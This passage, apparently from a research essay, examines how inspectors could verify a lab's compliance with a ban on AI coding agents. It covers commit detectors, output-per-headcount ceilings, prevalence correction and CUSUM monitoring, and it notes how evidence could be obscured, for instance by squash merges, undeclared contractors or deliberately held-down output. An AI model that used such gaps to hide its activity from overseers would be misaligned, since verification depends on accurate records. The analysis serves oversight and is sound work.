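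This doesn't mean the original 0.786 was a mistake, since a long message is evidence of an agent as long as agents write long messages and people mostly don't. But it's evidence about who wrote the message, and someone else may have written the code. An agent that makes a commit will often write the message too, as Robbes and colleagues note, but Lindqvist could also let an agent edit the files and then type a five-word message herself. Conversely, GitHub (2025) announced that Copilot now suggests messages for changes people make in GitHub's web file editor.

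An inspector would therefore need to know a private lab's commit message habits before trusting one of these detectors. Human commits could look like Claude Code's if the lab requires a detailed explanation with every commit, and agents' commits could look human if staff routinely squash merge under a short title.

Detectors that use only code also do badly in a broader test. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled two million code samples written by people, by 77 AI models, or by both. For one task, they trained detectors on solutions to algorithm problems in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and other kinds of code. The detectors' macro F1, which gives the human and AI classes equal weight, averaged 0.63 on familiar problems in familiar languages, but only 0.20 on research code and general software in those same languages. Random guessing scored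 about 0.46 over the whole test.

That is a harsh test, since an inspector could train a detector on the lab's own code instead of on algorithm problems. But detector performance fell most when the kind of software changed, and an AI lab's research code may be unlike anything in a public training set. Orel and colleagues also excluded samples shorter than six lines, and many research changes are shorter than that. Some human samples were misclassified by every detector, although the researchers found nothing obviously machine-like in them.

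### Unfamiliar agents and later months

A frontier lab may use internal agents that no outside researcher has seen. To measure how well a detector would recognise an unfamiliar agent, Horikawa and colleagues removed one agent at a time from the training data, along with every repository where it appeared, and tested the detector on that agent. XGBoost's AUC was 0.702 for Claude Code and 0.706 for Copilot. TF-IDF did worse, at 0.524 and 0.630, so the words that identify one agent are little help in recognising another. The AUCs hardly changed when every version of the detector was trained on the same number of commits, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the losses.

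The cutoffs transferred even less well between agents. With a cutoff chosen using data from the other agents, XGBoost caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's 141,034 commits, or about 700. Its precision was 0.069, and Claude Code made 6.0% of the commits in the test, so picking commits at random would have been almost as precise.

XGBoost did much better on Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules, with AUCs of at least 0.893 when it had not trained on them. But these three agents had only 1,548 commits between them. The detector may also have recognised them because they write long messages like those of Claude Code, which supplied most of its training examples.

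Detectors can also lose accuracy as the agents they were trained on change. Horikawa and colleagues trained XGBoost on commits from June 2025 and tested it, without retraining, on each of the following 14 months. The model's AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August 2026.

The likely cause is how projects merge Copilot's work. Copilot usually begins a pull request with a commit called "Initial plan", and a squash merge can copy that line into the combined message. The share of Copilot messages with this line fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April and later recovered. Bulleted lists from squash merges followed the same pattern. If a detector found fewer agent commits at a private lab, the inspector would have to check whether the lab had changed its merge settings before concluding that it was using fewer agents.

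For Claude Code, the model trained in June 2025 kept an AUC between 0.67 and 0.78, but it never caught more than 9.1% of the agent's commits in any later month. Its precision rose from 0.028 to 0.320 over the period because Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. The detector was no better at telling Claude Code's commits from the others.

Newer training data improved the classification of Claude Code commits but brought no clear gain for Copilot. When the training period ran to July 2026, XGBoost's AUC for Claude Code in August rose from 0.705 to 0.752, and TF-IDF's rose from 0.631 to 0.801. An inspector would therefore need recent, correctly labelled commits from the agents a lab uses, and only the lab could supply them for its internal agents.

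### Which agent, or any agent at all?

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) reports a much higher figure, an F1 of 97.2%, for an XGBoost classifier trained to identify which of five agents had made a pull request. But all 33,580 pull requests in the study came from agents, and the classifier had to choose one of the five for each. If Lindqvist submitted a pull request she had written by hand, the classifier would still attribute it to an agent.

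The figure also overstates how well the classifier tells agents apart, because Codex made 65% of the pull requests and was easy to recognise, which raised the average. The classifier found only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests and mistook most of the rest for Devin's.

Some of what looked like writing style was the agents' labels. The most important measurement was the proportion of commit messages with more than one line, and a co-author credit adds a line to any message. In August, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) removed the labels before taking any measurements. The proportion of multi-line messages fell from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot. The January study had described Codex's commit messages as more detailed than other agents', but *AgenTag* found they were the shortest.

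Detecting Claude Code depended most on its label, because AIDev identifies its pull requests by the co-author line. A classifier that read the text of the pull requests and commits achieved an F1 of 0.717 for Claude Code with the labels in place and 0.446 without them. For Codex and Copilot, removing the labels lowered F1 by less than 0.02.

*AgenTag* also added 6,618 pull requests that AIDev classed as human, to test whether an agent was involved at all. With equal numbers of human and agent pull requests, the detector reached an F1 of 0.89. It reached 0.85 from the title and description alone and 0.65 from the code alone. Horikawa and colleagues found the same pattern in commits. Part of the difference between the two groups could have come from the projects rather than the authors, so Ghaleb also used only repositories that contained both groups and tested on repositories the detector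 had not been trained on. The F1 from the title and description was then 0.81.

Most of the gap between an F1 of 0.89 and a precision of 0.332 comes from measuring the F1 on equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. If Ghaleb's detector classified 89% of each group correctly, and 5.9% of 10,000 pull requests came from agents, it would flag 525 of the 590 from agents and 1,035 of the 9,410 from people. Its precision would then be about 34%. If it classified 81% of each group correctly, its precision would be about 21%.

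Even so, the detector would find 89% of the agents' work at about the same precision as TF-IDF, which found half of the agent commits. CodeBERT found 81% of the agent commits from the messages alone, but its precision at the same agent share was only 0.169. The detector may do better partly because a pull request contains more text, including a title, a description and often several commit messages. If a lab keeps its pull requests, an inspector should ask for them along with the commits.

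Both of Ghaleb's studies measured the hour and weekday of submission, but neither lists timing among the strongest signals. Nobody appears to have published a test of how much timing alone, or the gaps between commits, helps classify a single commit.

The published precision figures may be somewhat too low, because some of the apparent false positives are probably agents' work. Among the AIDev human pull requests that Ghaleb's detector rated more than 90% likely to come from an agent, 39% carried explicit signs of AI use, compared with 5.0% of all the human pull requests. The detector never saw those signs. Horikawa and colleagues' human group probably contains unlabelled agent commits too, but they had not yet checked its highest-scoring commits by hand. They also warn that detecting agent commits whose labels were hidden for an experiment isn't the same as detecting agent use that a developer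 never disclosed.

At a private lab, commits from before 2025 would provide cleaner examples of human work. But people have since started writing longer commit messages and making larger changes. XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.841 when the human commits came from 2023–24 and 0.792 when they came from 2025–26. If an inspector tested a detector on a lab's old commits, it would therefore seem more accurate than it would be on new ones.

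## How much code is too much for a lab's headcount?

Detectors make too many mistakes for an inspector to say who made each of a lab's commits. Total output avoids that problem, because the inspector only has to ask whether the declared staff could have produced all of the code. The comparison needs a headcount ceiling, which is the most code a given number of people could plausibly produce in a given time:

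$$C = N \times r \times m$$

Here *N* is the number of declared developers, *r* is what one developer usually produces in a month without agents, and *m* is a margin for variation. Suppose a lab declares ten developers, each would normally open 20 pull requests a month, and the inspector allows a margin of 1.5. The ceiling is then 10 × 20 × 1.5 = 300. If the lab opened 500, at least 200 would be beyond what ten people usually produce without agents. The extra pull requests may have come from agents or from contractors the lab didn't declare.

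### How much does one developer produce?

An inspector first has to choose what to count. Lines of code measure volume most directly, but copying in a library can add more lines in a minute than a developer writes in a year. Commit counts depend on how often people save their work and on whether the lab squashes commits when merging. Pull requests correspond more closely to finished work, but one team may put a feature in a single pull request while another spreads it over ten.

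Output also varies widely between programmers. Cyberchitta, a personal blog, compares the output of well-known open-source programmers in two periods. In the earlier period, Mitchell Hashimoto, who founded the software company HashiCorp, changed 337 lines per active day. Anthony Fu, a core developer of the web framework Vue.js, changed 3,011, about nine times as many.

In a large lab, these individual differences mostly average out. Even if the standard deviation between developers were as large as the average, the average of 300 developers would have a standard error of only about 6%, which a margin of 1.15 would cover. Differences between companies don't shrink this way, because everyone at a company shares its habits.

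Those differences can be large. Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks the work of engineering teams, found that customers using no AI tools averaged 1.36 pull requests per engineer per week, or roughly 6 a month. Active developers at another software company averaged 21.2 a month, 3.6 times as many, in early 2025, before AI wrote much of its code. Counting only active developers can't explain much of the gap, because months in which an engineer opened no pull requests made up only about 12% of the total at that company. The two workforces may divide their work differently.

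### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by Hao He and colleagues, covers the second company, which sells software to other businesses. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company did not limit how much they could use the tools.

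They reached the target in the tenth month.

| Per active developer per month | January–April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Commits | 79 | 150 |
| Lines changed | 5,246 | 12,505 |
| Days with activity | 14.1 | 15.2 |

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, so developers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New hires don't explain the rise either, because the 246 developers who were active throughout increased their own output 2.3 times.

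Longer hours explain only a small part of the increase in output. Off-hours activity at this company rose from 7% to 11%, and the extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. An inspector who looked only at commit times would have seen a modest change, even though output had doubled.

To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing with use. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. This is less than the raw doubling because it leaves out changes that affected everyone. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Some of the comparison group had also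 used AI. Of the 113 developers with no AI use in the tool logs, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made.

By the end of the study, about 90% of all pull requests had that label. If the label is accurate, developers went from about 21 pull requests a month, nearly all their own work, to about 4 of their own and 40 from AI. AI therefore replaced most of the human work and also raised the total, but a headcount ceiling can detect only the rise in the total.

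Code review changed more than working hours did. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved many more without comment.

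Review records could support a second ceiling on how much code a lab's staff could account for. If a lab claimed that people read every change, an inspector could check whether its reviewers had time to do so. Approvals without comments would be a problem for this check, because a reviewer can approve a pull request without reading it.

### The ceiling for 300 developers

A lab with 300 developers and the same output per person as this company would open 6,360 pull requests a month at the early 2025 rate and 13,290 at the April 2026 rate. If the lab's total output *Q* is above the ceiling *C*, a share of 1 − *C*/*Q* of that output remains unexplained.

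| Margin | Ceiling in pull requests a month | Share of 13,290 left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,360 | 52% |
| 1.5 | 9,540 | 28% |
| 2 | 12,720 | 4% |
| 3 | 19,080 | None |

The unexplained share is the minimum that agents or some other source must have contributed. Even with no margin, it is 52% at a company that labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-made, and with a margin of 3 the lab would pass.

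Output normally varies so much between companies that a doubling doesn't stand out. At the average rate for Jellyfish's customers without AI, 300 developers would open about 1,800 pull requests a month. The company that He and colleagues studied would have exceeded a ceiling of twice that, about 3,500, before its developers used much AI. A ceiling based on that company's rate, 12,720 a month, would be too high for Jellyfish's customers. When their engineers used AI every day they coded, they averaged 2.90 pull requests per engineer per week, or about 3,800 a month for 300 developers. That is more than double the rate without AI, but only 30% of the ceiling.

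Most companies' output also rises by much less than half. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used Jellyfish's records from 718 companies to compare those that adopted coding agents early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised lines added by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These figures are averages for whole companies, including employees who hardly used the agents, but an inspector would also see only company-wide output. A rise of 23% would take the 300 developers from 6,360 pull requests to about 7,800, which is under every ceiling in the table except the one with no margin.

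The lab's own past is a better guide, as it is for working hours. If a lab's developers had averaged 21 pull requests a month for years and then averaged 44, the inspector would have good reason to ask why, whatever other companies did. The comparison has to use output per person. Total output at He and colleagues' company grew 3.1 times, but about a third of that growth, on a proportional scale, came from having more active developers.

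The age of the codebase matters as well. Starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. A lab that had just started a new codebase could therefore show a larger jump than one that used agents equally heavily on old code.

Because labs already depend on agents, an inspector would expect output per person to fall when a ban on agents took effect, perhaps most of the way back to its level before agents. A lab whose output per person didn't fall would need to explain why. A lab that kept using agents could hide this by deliberately holding its output down, but it would lose some of the benefit of using them.

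### One engineer and 64 agents

In the extreme cases, output far more than doubles. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for faults in it, while Sumner watched and corrected the process. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The new version added just over a million lines to the repository, and at the busiest point the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

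Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a model Anthropic had not yet released, so his work is also evidence of what one person at a frontier lab can do.

Almost any ceiling on one person's output would flag these million lines of code. The average developer in He and colleagues' study changed 5,246 lines a month before AI became common there, and at that rate a million lines would take about 192 months. Even Anthony Fu, at 3,011 lines a day, would need about 335 working days.

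Applied to a whole lab, the same ceiling could miss it, and the result depends on the unit:

| Unit | Usual month for 300 developers | The Bun port | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 1,574,000 | 1,009,000 | 64% |
| Commits | 23,700 | 6,502 | 27% |
| Pull requests | 6,360 | 1 | 0.02% |

All three totals would stay below a ceiling with a margin of 2. The port was a single pull request, so it would add only one to a count of pull requests. An inspector should therefore calculate ceilings for individuals and small teams as well as for the lab, and in more than one unit.

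Counting pull requests works better for someone who makes many small changes. In January 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny said he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). At the average of 21.2 pull requests a month, one developer would need more than two months to ship those 49, but they are less than 1% of what 300 developers would ship in a month.

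Sumner also published hourly commit counts for the port, which is rare for work by agents. About 24% of the commits came between midnight and 6 am Pacific time, close to the 25% that a constant rate would produce. The rate varied widely, though, with more than half of all commits on 6 May and 695 in the busiest hour. This is only one project, and most of the night commits came from the early morning of 6 May, but it shows agents working heavily at hours when few people commit.

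The port suited agents unusually well because they had a finished program to copy, and Bun's large test suite could check the result automatically. Line counts are also a poor measure of labour. A million lines would take one person 16 years at the rate of the developers in He and colleagues' study, but three years by Sumner's own estimate. Translating existing code takes much less thought per line than writing something new.

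### What the AI labs report

Frontier labs report much larger increases than He and colleagues found. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and were eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

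An eightfold rise would put 63% of the lines above a ceiling with a margin of 3. The increase was smaller earlier, however. Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, puts it at 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 (Kwa 2026). Kwa thinks AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at 2.5 times, so the same ceiling would not have flagged the company at a time when agents were probably doing most of the coding.

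OpenAI seems to have seen a similar rise. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, tracks the lines of code its staff change and the experiments they run. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) reads OpenAI's charts as showing about eight times as much code per contributor, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that its models wrote or helped write a share of its code similar to Anthropic's. Google does not seem to have published a figure for code per engineer.

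The reported share of AI-written code depends on which code a lab counts. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% covers merged code, while its leaders have given 90% or more for a wider category that includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an earlier estimate, put the share closer to 50% for merged code and closer to 90% for all code that was at all useful, including single-use scripts. A ceiling calculated from the main repository would leave out most of those scripts.

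Much of what agents write, including plans, failed attempts and messages, never becomes merged code, so the growth in merged lines understates the growth in their activity. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher's AI tools generated over 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

Public software has also grown quickly, so recent data is a poor basis for estimating the rate at which humans produce code. GitHub received about one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026, according to Anthropic. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) describes record numbers of commits and pushes. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that users made 17.9 billion pushes and merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to 30 September 2026. In September, agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests,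 about six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%.

By these figures, pull requests without an agent's first draft also increased, from roughly 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. More people may have joined GitHub, or agents may have done work that GitHub did not attribute to them. Either way, a value of *r* calculated from public activity in 2026 would probably be too high, and so would the ceiling.

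### Who counts as staff?

A ceiling is accurate only if the headcount used to set it is accurate. Suppose a lab declares 300 developers but also uses 100 contractors who write code at the same rate of 21.2 pull requests a month. Together they open 8,480 a month, or about 28 for each declared developer. With a margin of 1.25, the lab would exceed its ceiling without using any agents. The inspector would need a list of everyone who can commit to the repository, checked against payroll and contractors' invoices.

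Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. If the lab counted 300 managers and salespeople as developers, its ceiling would double. Job titles are also becoming less reliable, because people who rarely wrote code can now contribute with AI. In He and colleagues' study, managers' output rose by about 86% when they started using AI, more than any other group's.

Counting only people who have recently committed code avoids some of this padding, but less of it when the period is long. Kwa notes that Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who committed anything in the previous twelve months, so someone who made one small change in January would still count in December and pull down the average.

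### Imported code and short ideas

An honest lab can exceed a limit on lines of code by importing code or generating it by machine. When He and colleagues measured code output, they capped the size of the largest 1% of pull requests, because a handful with copied libraries or generated files would otherwise have dominated the totals. This is sensible for measuring ordinary productivity, but it would hide the event an inspector wants to find. A cap would reduce the million-line Bun port to the size of a merely large pull request. It would be safer to set the largest changes aside and ask the lab where each one came from. The inspector can then compare any copied library with its original.

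Even an accurate line count is weak evidence of how much research a lab has done. METR (2026) warns that code production is hard to translate into research productivity. Chen and Stratton found that the 30% rise in lines brought no significant rise in the number of tasks companies finished, and they could rule out a rise of more than 12%. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) discusses data in which AI use increased lines of code more than tenfold but increased software releases by far less.

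Kwa tried to calculate what eight times as much code means for research. The simplest version assumes that a researcher's output depends on both coding and other work, such as choosing experiments. If coding took up a fraction β of the researcher's time before AI and the amount of code has grown by a factor *M*, then research output grows by a factor

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

If β is one half and *M* is 8, *U* is about 2.8. Eight times the code would therefore mean nearly three times the research per person, even if AI helped only with coding. The result hardly changes if coding and other work can partly replace each other.

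Lines of code overstate the growth in researchers' output if the new code is worth less than the old. AI may use more lines for the same function. In a 2025 experiment, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Researchers may also ask agents for tools they would never have bothered to write, such as a diagram of every task in a project. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents have multiplied the output of Anthropic's researchers by about 2.5, but other METR staff disagree with the analysis.

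Wordy or useless code is still evidence for an inspector enforcing a ban, because somebody or something had to write it. But it would mislead an inspector enforcing a speed limit on research, who cares how much the lab achieves. In either case, staying below the ceiling doesn't show that a lab has complied, since an important research change can be very short.

### Counting hours instead of lines

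Another approach is to estimate how long a person would have needed to do the work. Epoch AI, a research group, did this for about 7,500 pull requests. It gave three AI models each pull request's title, description, commit messages, line counts and a sample of the changed code, and had them estimate the hours a person would need. It then took the median of the three estimates and divided those hours among the days each contributor had worked on the pull request.

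Working hours have a limit that doesn't depend on a company's habits, because no one can work more than 24 hours in a day. A team of 300 developers would work about 78,000 hours a month at 60 hours a week each, or about 130,000 at 100 hours a week. Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year comes to roughly 6,000 hours, but the 11 days of the Bun port contained only 264.

This method also handles translated or repetitive code better than a line count, because the models can account for the smaller amount of work per line. But the models were given only one pull request at a time, so they could not detect code that had been written elsewhere or already counted. Epoch AI removed six pull requests for this reason.

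The main drawback is that a model has to read some of the lab's code. The inspector could be shown only the model's result, as in the AI-assisted code review that Scher proposes. The inspector would then have to trust the model's estimate of how fast a skilled person works, and a twofold error in that estimate would matter as much as the choice of margin does for pull requests.

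## Can weak evidence from single commits support a verdict on a whole lab?

A detector can be wrong about most of the commits it flags and still help estimate what share of a lab's commits agents make. If it flags agents' commits more often than people's, it will flag a larger share of the lab's commits when agents make more of them. An inspector who knows both rates can use the overall share flagged to estimate the agents' share, without knowing who made any particular commit.

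### From flagged commits to an agent share

Let *p* be the agent share, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, which is the fraction of human commits it flags. The fraction of all commits it flags, *q*, is then

$$q = p\,r + (1-p)\,f$$

and solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

In the test by Horikawa and colleagues, XGBoost had a recall of 0.473 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.13. At a lab where agents made half the commits, it would flag 0.5 × 0.473 + 0.5 × 0.13, or about 30% of all commits. An inspector who saw 30% flagged could calculate (0.30 − 0.13) / (0.473 − 0.13) and estimate that agents made about half the commits.

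Epidemiologists have used this formula for decades to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) applies it to antibody surveys. Machine learning researchers call it "adjusted count", as in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021).

The correction is small when the detector is good. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The classifier caught 82.5% of the flawed add-ons and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the rest. It flagged 26.1% of all add-ons, and the formula raised the estimate only to 26.5%. XGBoost's raw count is much further off. It gives 30% when the true share is 50%, and 13% when the true share is zero.

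A poor detector also needs more data. With 10,000 independent commits, half of them by agents, XGBoost's estimate has a margin of sampling error of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with one point for a perfect detector. XGBoost would need about seven times as many commits to match the perfect detector's margin. A lab with hundreds of developers could produce that many within a few months.

### When the error rates are wrong

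The 13% false-alarm rate comes from public projects, and a particular lab's rate may be higher or lower. Suppose a lab uses no agents but requires a detailed message with every commit, so the detector flags 20% of its commits. An inspector who assumes the 13% rate will calculate (0.20 − 0.13) / 0.343 and conclude that agents made about 20% of the commits.

Collecting more commits would not help, as with the estimate from office hours. A million commits would give 20.4%, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points.

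The size of the error depends on how much the lab really uses agents:

| True agent share | Estimate if the detector flags 8% of human commits | Estimate if it flags 13% | Estimate if it flags 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −15% | 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 14% | 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 43% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 71% | 75% | 80% |

At a lab where agents make three quarters of the commits, the three estimates are within nine points of one another, because there are few human commits to mistake for agent work. At a lab that has stopped using agents, the estimates differ by as much as 35 points. The method is therefore least reliable for checking compliance with a ban on agents, which is what an inspector would most want to use it for.

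A negative share is impossible, so a negative estimate is at least a sign that the assumed false-alarm rate is too high. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists negative estimates as one of the estimator's main limitations. Rounding them up to zero would be a mistake, though, because a lab that was breaking a ban could then appear to have no agents. For example, if the detector flags 8% of human commits and agents make a tenth of all commits, the estimate is −3%.

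The recall can be wrong too. If a lab's in-house agent made half the commits but triggered the detector only 25% of the time, the agent's share would appear to be 17%. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, the detector flagged about 0.5% of Claude Code's commits and about 0.4% of people's. With *r* and *f* that close, the denominator is nearly zero and the estimate could be almost anything.

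Recall measured on labelled commits may also leave out whole groups of agents, such as Codex, because squash merging usually erases its label.

Recall and the flagged fraction must also refer to the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimated that an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions caught about a fifth of the defects. If such a check reports defects in 10% of cases, the formula puts the true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the false-alarm rate. The paper presents this range as only a rough illustration, partly because it measured recall over types of defect, not individual turns of a conversation. An inspector would make the same error by measuring recall on pull requests and applying it to commits. The formula also could not correct the result for one of the paper's batches, in which the check flagged nothing.

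A stricter cutoff for flagging commits may help. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* describes several ways to choose a cutoff that makes the estimate more stable. If XGBoost flags only its highest-scoring 1% of commits, its recall falls to 0.053, but its false-alarm rate falls proportionally further, to about 0.007. If people at an agent-free lab triggered false alarms 1.5 times as often as expected, the estimated agent share would be 19% with the usual cutoff and 8% with the strict one. This assumes that the false-alarm rate rises by the same proportion at both cutoffs, which nobody appears to have tested on commits.

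### Which commits should the inspector compare with?

To estimate a lab's agent share well, the inspector needs the false-alarm rate for that lab's own staff. For an agent-free lab, every point of error in this rate moves the estimate by about three points. Measuring it to within one point would take about 4,300 commits that the inspector knows people wrote. There are three obvious places to look for a baseline:

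| Baseline | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Public projects | Researchers have already measured error rates on millions of commits | The lab's staff may write code and messages differently |
| The lab before it used agents | The commits are the lab's own and almost all human | The staff and their habits have changed |
| The lab just before a ban | The staff, projects and tools are current | Agents made most of the commits |

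Public projects are the easiest to use, but Horikawa and colleagues selected mature, active repositories and caution that these don't represent private or new ones. Public projects can provide a reasonable first guess at the false-alarm rate, and the inspector should allow for a range around it.

The lab's older commit history reflects its own practices, but people now write longer commit messages. A false-alarm rate from 2023 would therefore probably be too low for 2026, and the inspector would overestimate the agent share.

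The months just before a ban are recent enough to serve as a baseline, but if agents were already writing most of a lab's code, those months don't provide a human baseline. Selecting only the commits that the detector doesn't flag would not solve this, because most of those would be agents' work too.

One solution would be for the inspector to create a new baseline by running the detector on commits that some of the lab's developers write during a few weeks without AI. They could work in the kind of secured workplace that Scher lists as a verification mechanism, where researchers have no personal devices and use monitored computers. Developers at the software company in the previous section averaged 79 commits a month before AI was common there. At that rate, 54 developers would produce about 4,300 commits in a month. But the developers might write unusually careful messages because they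 knew they were being measured, and they might be out of practice at working without agents.

The baseline should also cover different kinds of work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same formula to correct a language model's judgements of 65,704 pairs, after checking the model's accuracy on 164 of them. The paper notes that this correction assumes the model is equally accurate across the full set. At a lab, engineers on a product team may write long messages while researchers write "try lr 3e-4", so the inspector should estimate each team's agent share separately.

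### What should happen when a ban begins

Although the months before a ban are a poor human baseline, they are very useful for measuring change. If *r* and *f* stay the same, then

$$q_{\text{before}} - q_{\text{after}} = (r-f)\,(p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}})$$

Suppose agents make 75% of the lab's commits before the ban and none afterwards. With a false-alarm rate of 13%, the flagged fraction falls from 39% to 13%, and with a rate of 20%, it falls from 40% to 20%. An inspector who used the wrong rate would misjudge the size of the fall but would still see that the lab had stopped using agents. If the flagged fraction stayed near 39% after the ban, wordy staff would be a poor explanation, because they had been just as wordy before.

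The rates may change, however. Agents often write the commit messages for changes people made themselves. If the ban stopped that too, messages would become shorter and false alarms rarer, so the flagged fraction could fall somewhat even if agents were still writing much of the code.

Output per person should also fall towards its level before agents. That would mean about half as many pull requests at the software company in the previous section, and nearly 90% fewer merged lines at Anthropic. The fall would probably be smaller if staff worked longer hours or the rules still allowed autocompletion. It might also take several weeks to appear while the lab finished reviewing code that agents wrote before the ban.

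A fall in the lab's total output would be less informative, because output could collapse when the lab closed its research projects, even if agents were doing all the remaining work. Scher informally estimates that criminalising frontier AI research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Under the draft treaty, labs could still run their existing models for customers, so the engineers who maintain those services would keep working. They would be a better group to follow, and the inspector could compare their output per person before and after the ban.

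### Watching for agents to return

A lab might comply at first and start using agents again months later. An inspector who looked at each week separately could miss a small increase, since the flagged fraction already varies from week to week. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small increases until their total is too large to be a coincidence.

Suppose a lab's flagged fraction averages 13% in the months after a ban, with a standard deviation of two points from week to week. The inspector wants to know if it rises to 16%, which is what would happen if agents started making about 9% of the commits. Halfway between the two is 14.5%. Each week, the inspector adds the difference between the flagged fraction, *x*, and 14.5 to a running total, *S*, which cannot go below zero:

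$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 14.5)$$

If the total exceeds 8, the inspector investigates. In the first six weeks, the detector flags 12%, 14%, 13%, 11%, 15% and 13% of commits, and the total never exceeds 0.5. Then the agents return:

| Week | Flagged | Difference from 14.5% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16% | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 17% | +2.5 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 15% | +0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 18% | +3.5 | 8.0 |
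| 11 | 16% | +1.5 | 9.5 |

The total passes 8 in week 11. A rule that flagged only single weeks above 19%, three standard deviations over the average, would have flagged none of these weeks. If the weekly figures are independent and normally distributed, CUSUM would take about six weeks on average to detect a change of this size, and the single-week rule would take about fifteen.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If agents made only 3% of the commits, the flagged fraction would rise by one percentage point, and the same test would take about a year and a half to detect it. The inspector could run a second test with a lower reference value alongside the first, but this would cause more false alarms.

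The more general form of the test compares how probable each new observation would be before and after a change, but the inspector has to guess what the data will look like afterwards. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) applies this form to nuclear plants. It runs two tests in parallel, one on how long a process takes and one on how much power it uses, and raises an alarm if either total gets too high. At a lab, the inspector could run one test on the flagged fraction and another on output per person.

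Release schedules and new projects at a lab can raise the flagged fraction for several weeks in a row, which breaks the tests' assumption of independence and causes extra false alarms. CUSUM can detect only a change, so it would miss a lab that never stopped using agents, because the flagged fraction would stay level. The inspector therefore has to confirm that the fraction fell at the start of the ban before using the period afterwards as a baseline.

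### How nuclear inspectors handle missing material

Nuclear inspectors have long had to judge whether a discrepancy in a plant's records is a measurement error or a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries do not divert plutonium or enriched uranium from civilian plants into weapons. Its starting point is material unaccounted for, or MUF, which is the amount the records imply a plant should hold minus the amount the operator measures:

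$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{additions} - \text{removals}) - \text{closing stock}$$

Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. According to the records, 250 kg should remain, but the operator measures 244 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kg. Some difference is normal because nobody can measure plutonium perfectly in solutions, powders and waste. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for this kind of plant, or about 10 kg here. It describes testing MUF against two or three times the uncertainty, so a MUF of less than 20 kg would not be statistically significant.

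The IAEA says it cannot rule out that eight kilograms is enough to make a nuclear weapon, and the plant could lose that much without failing the test.

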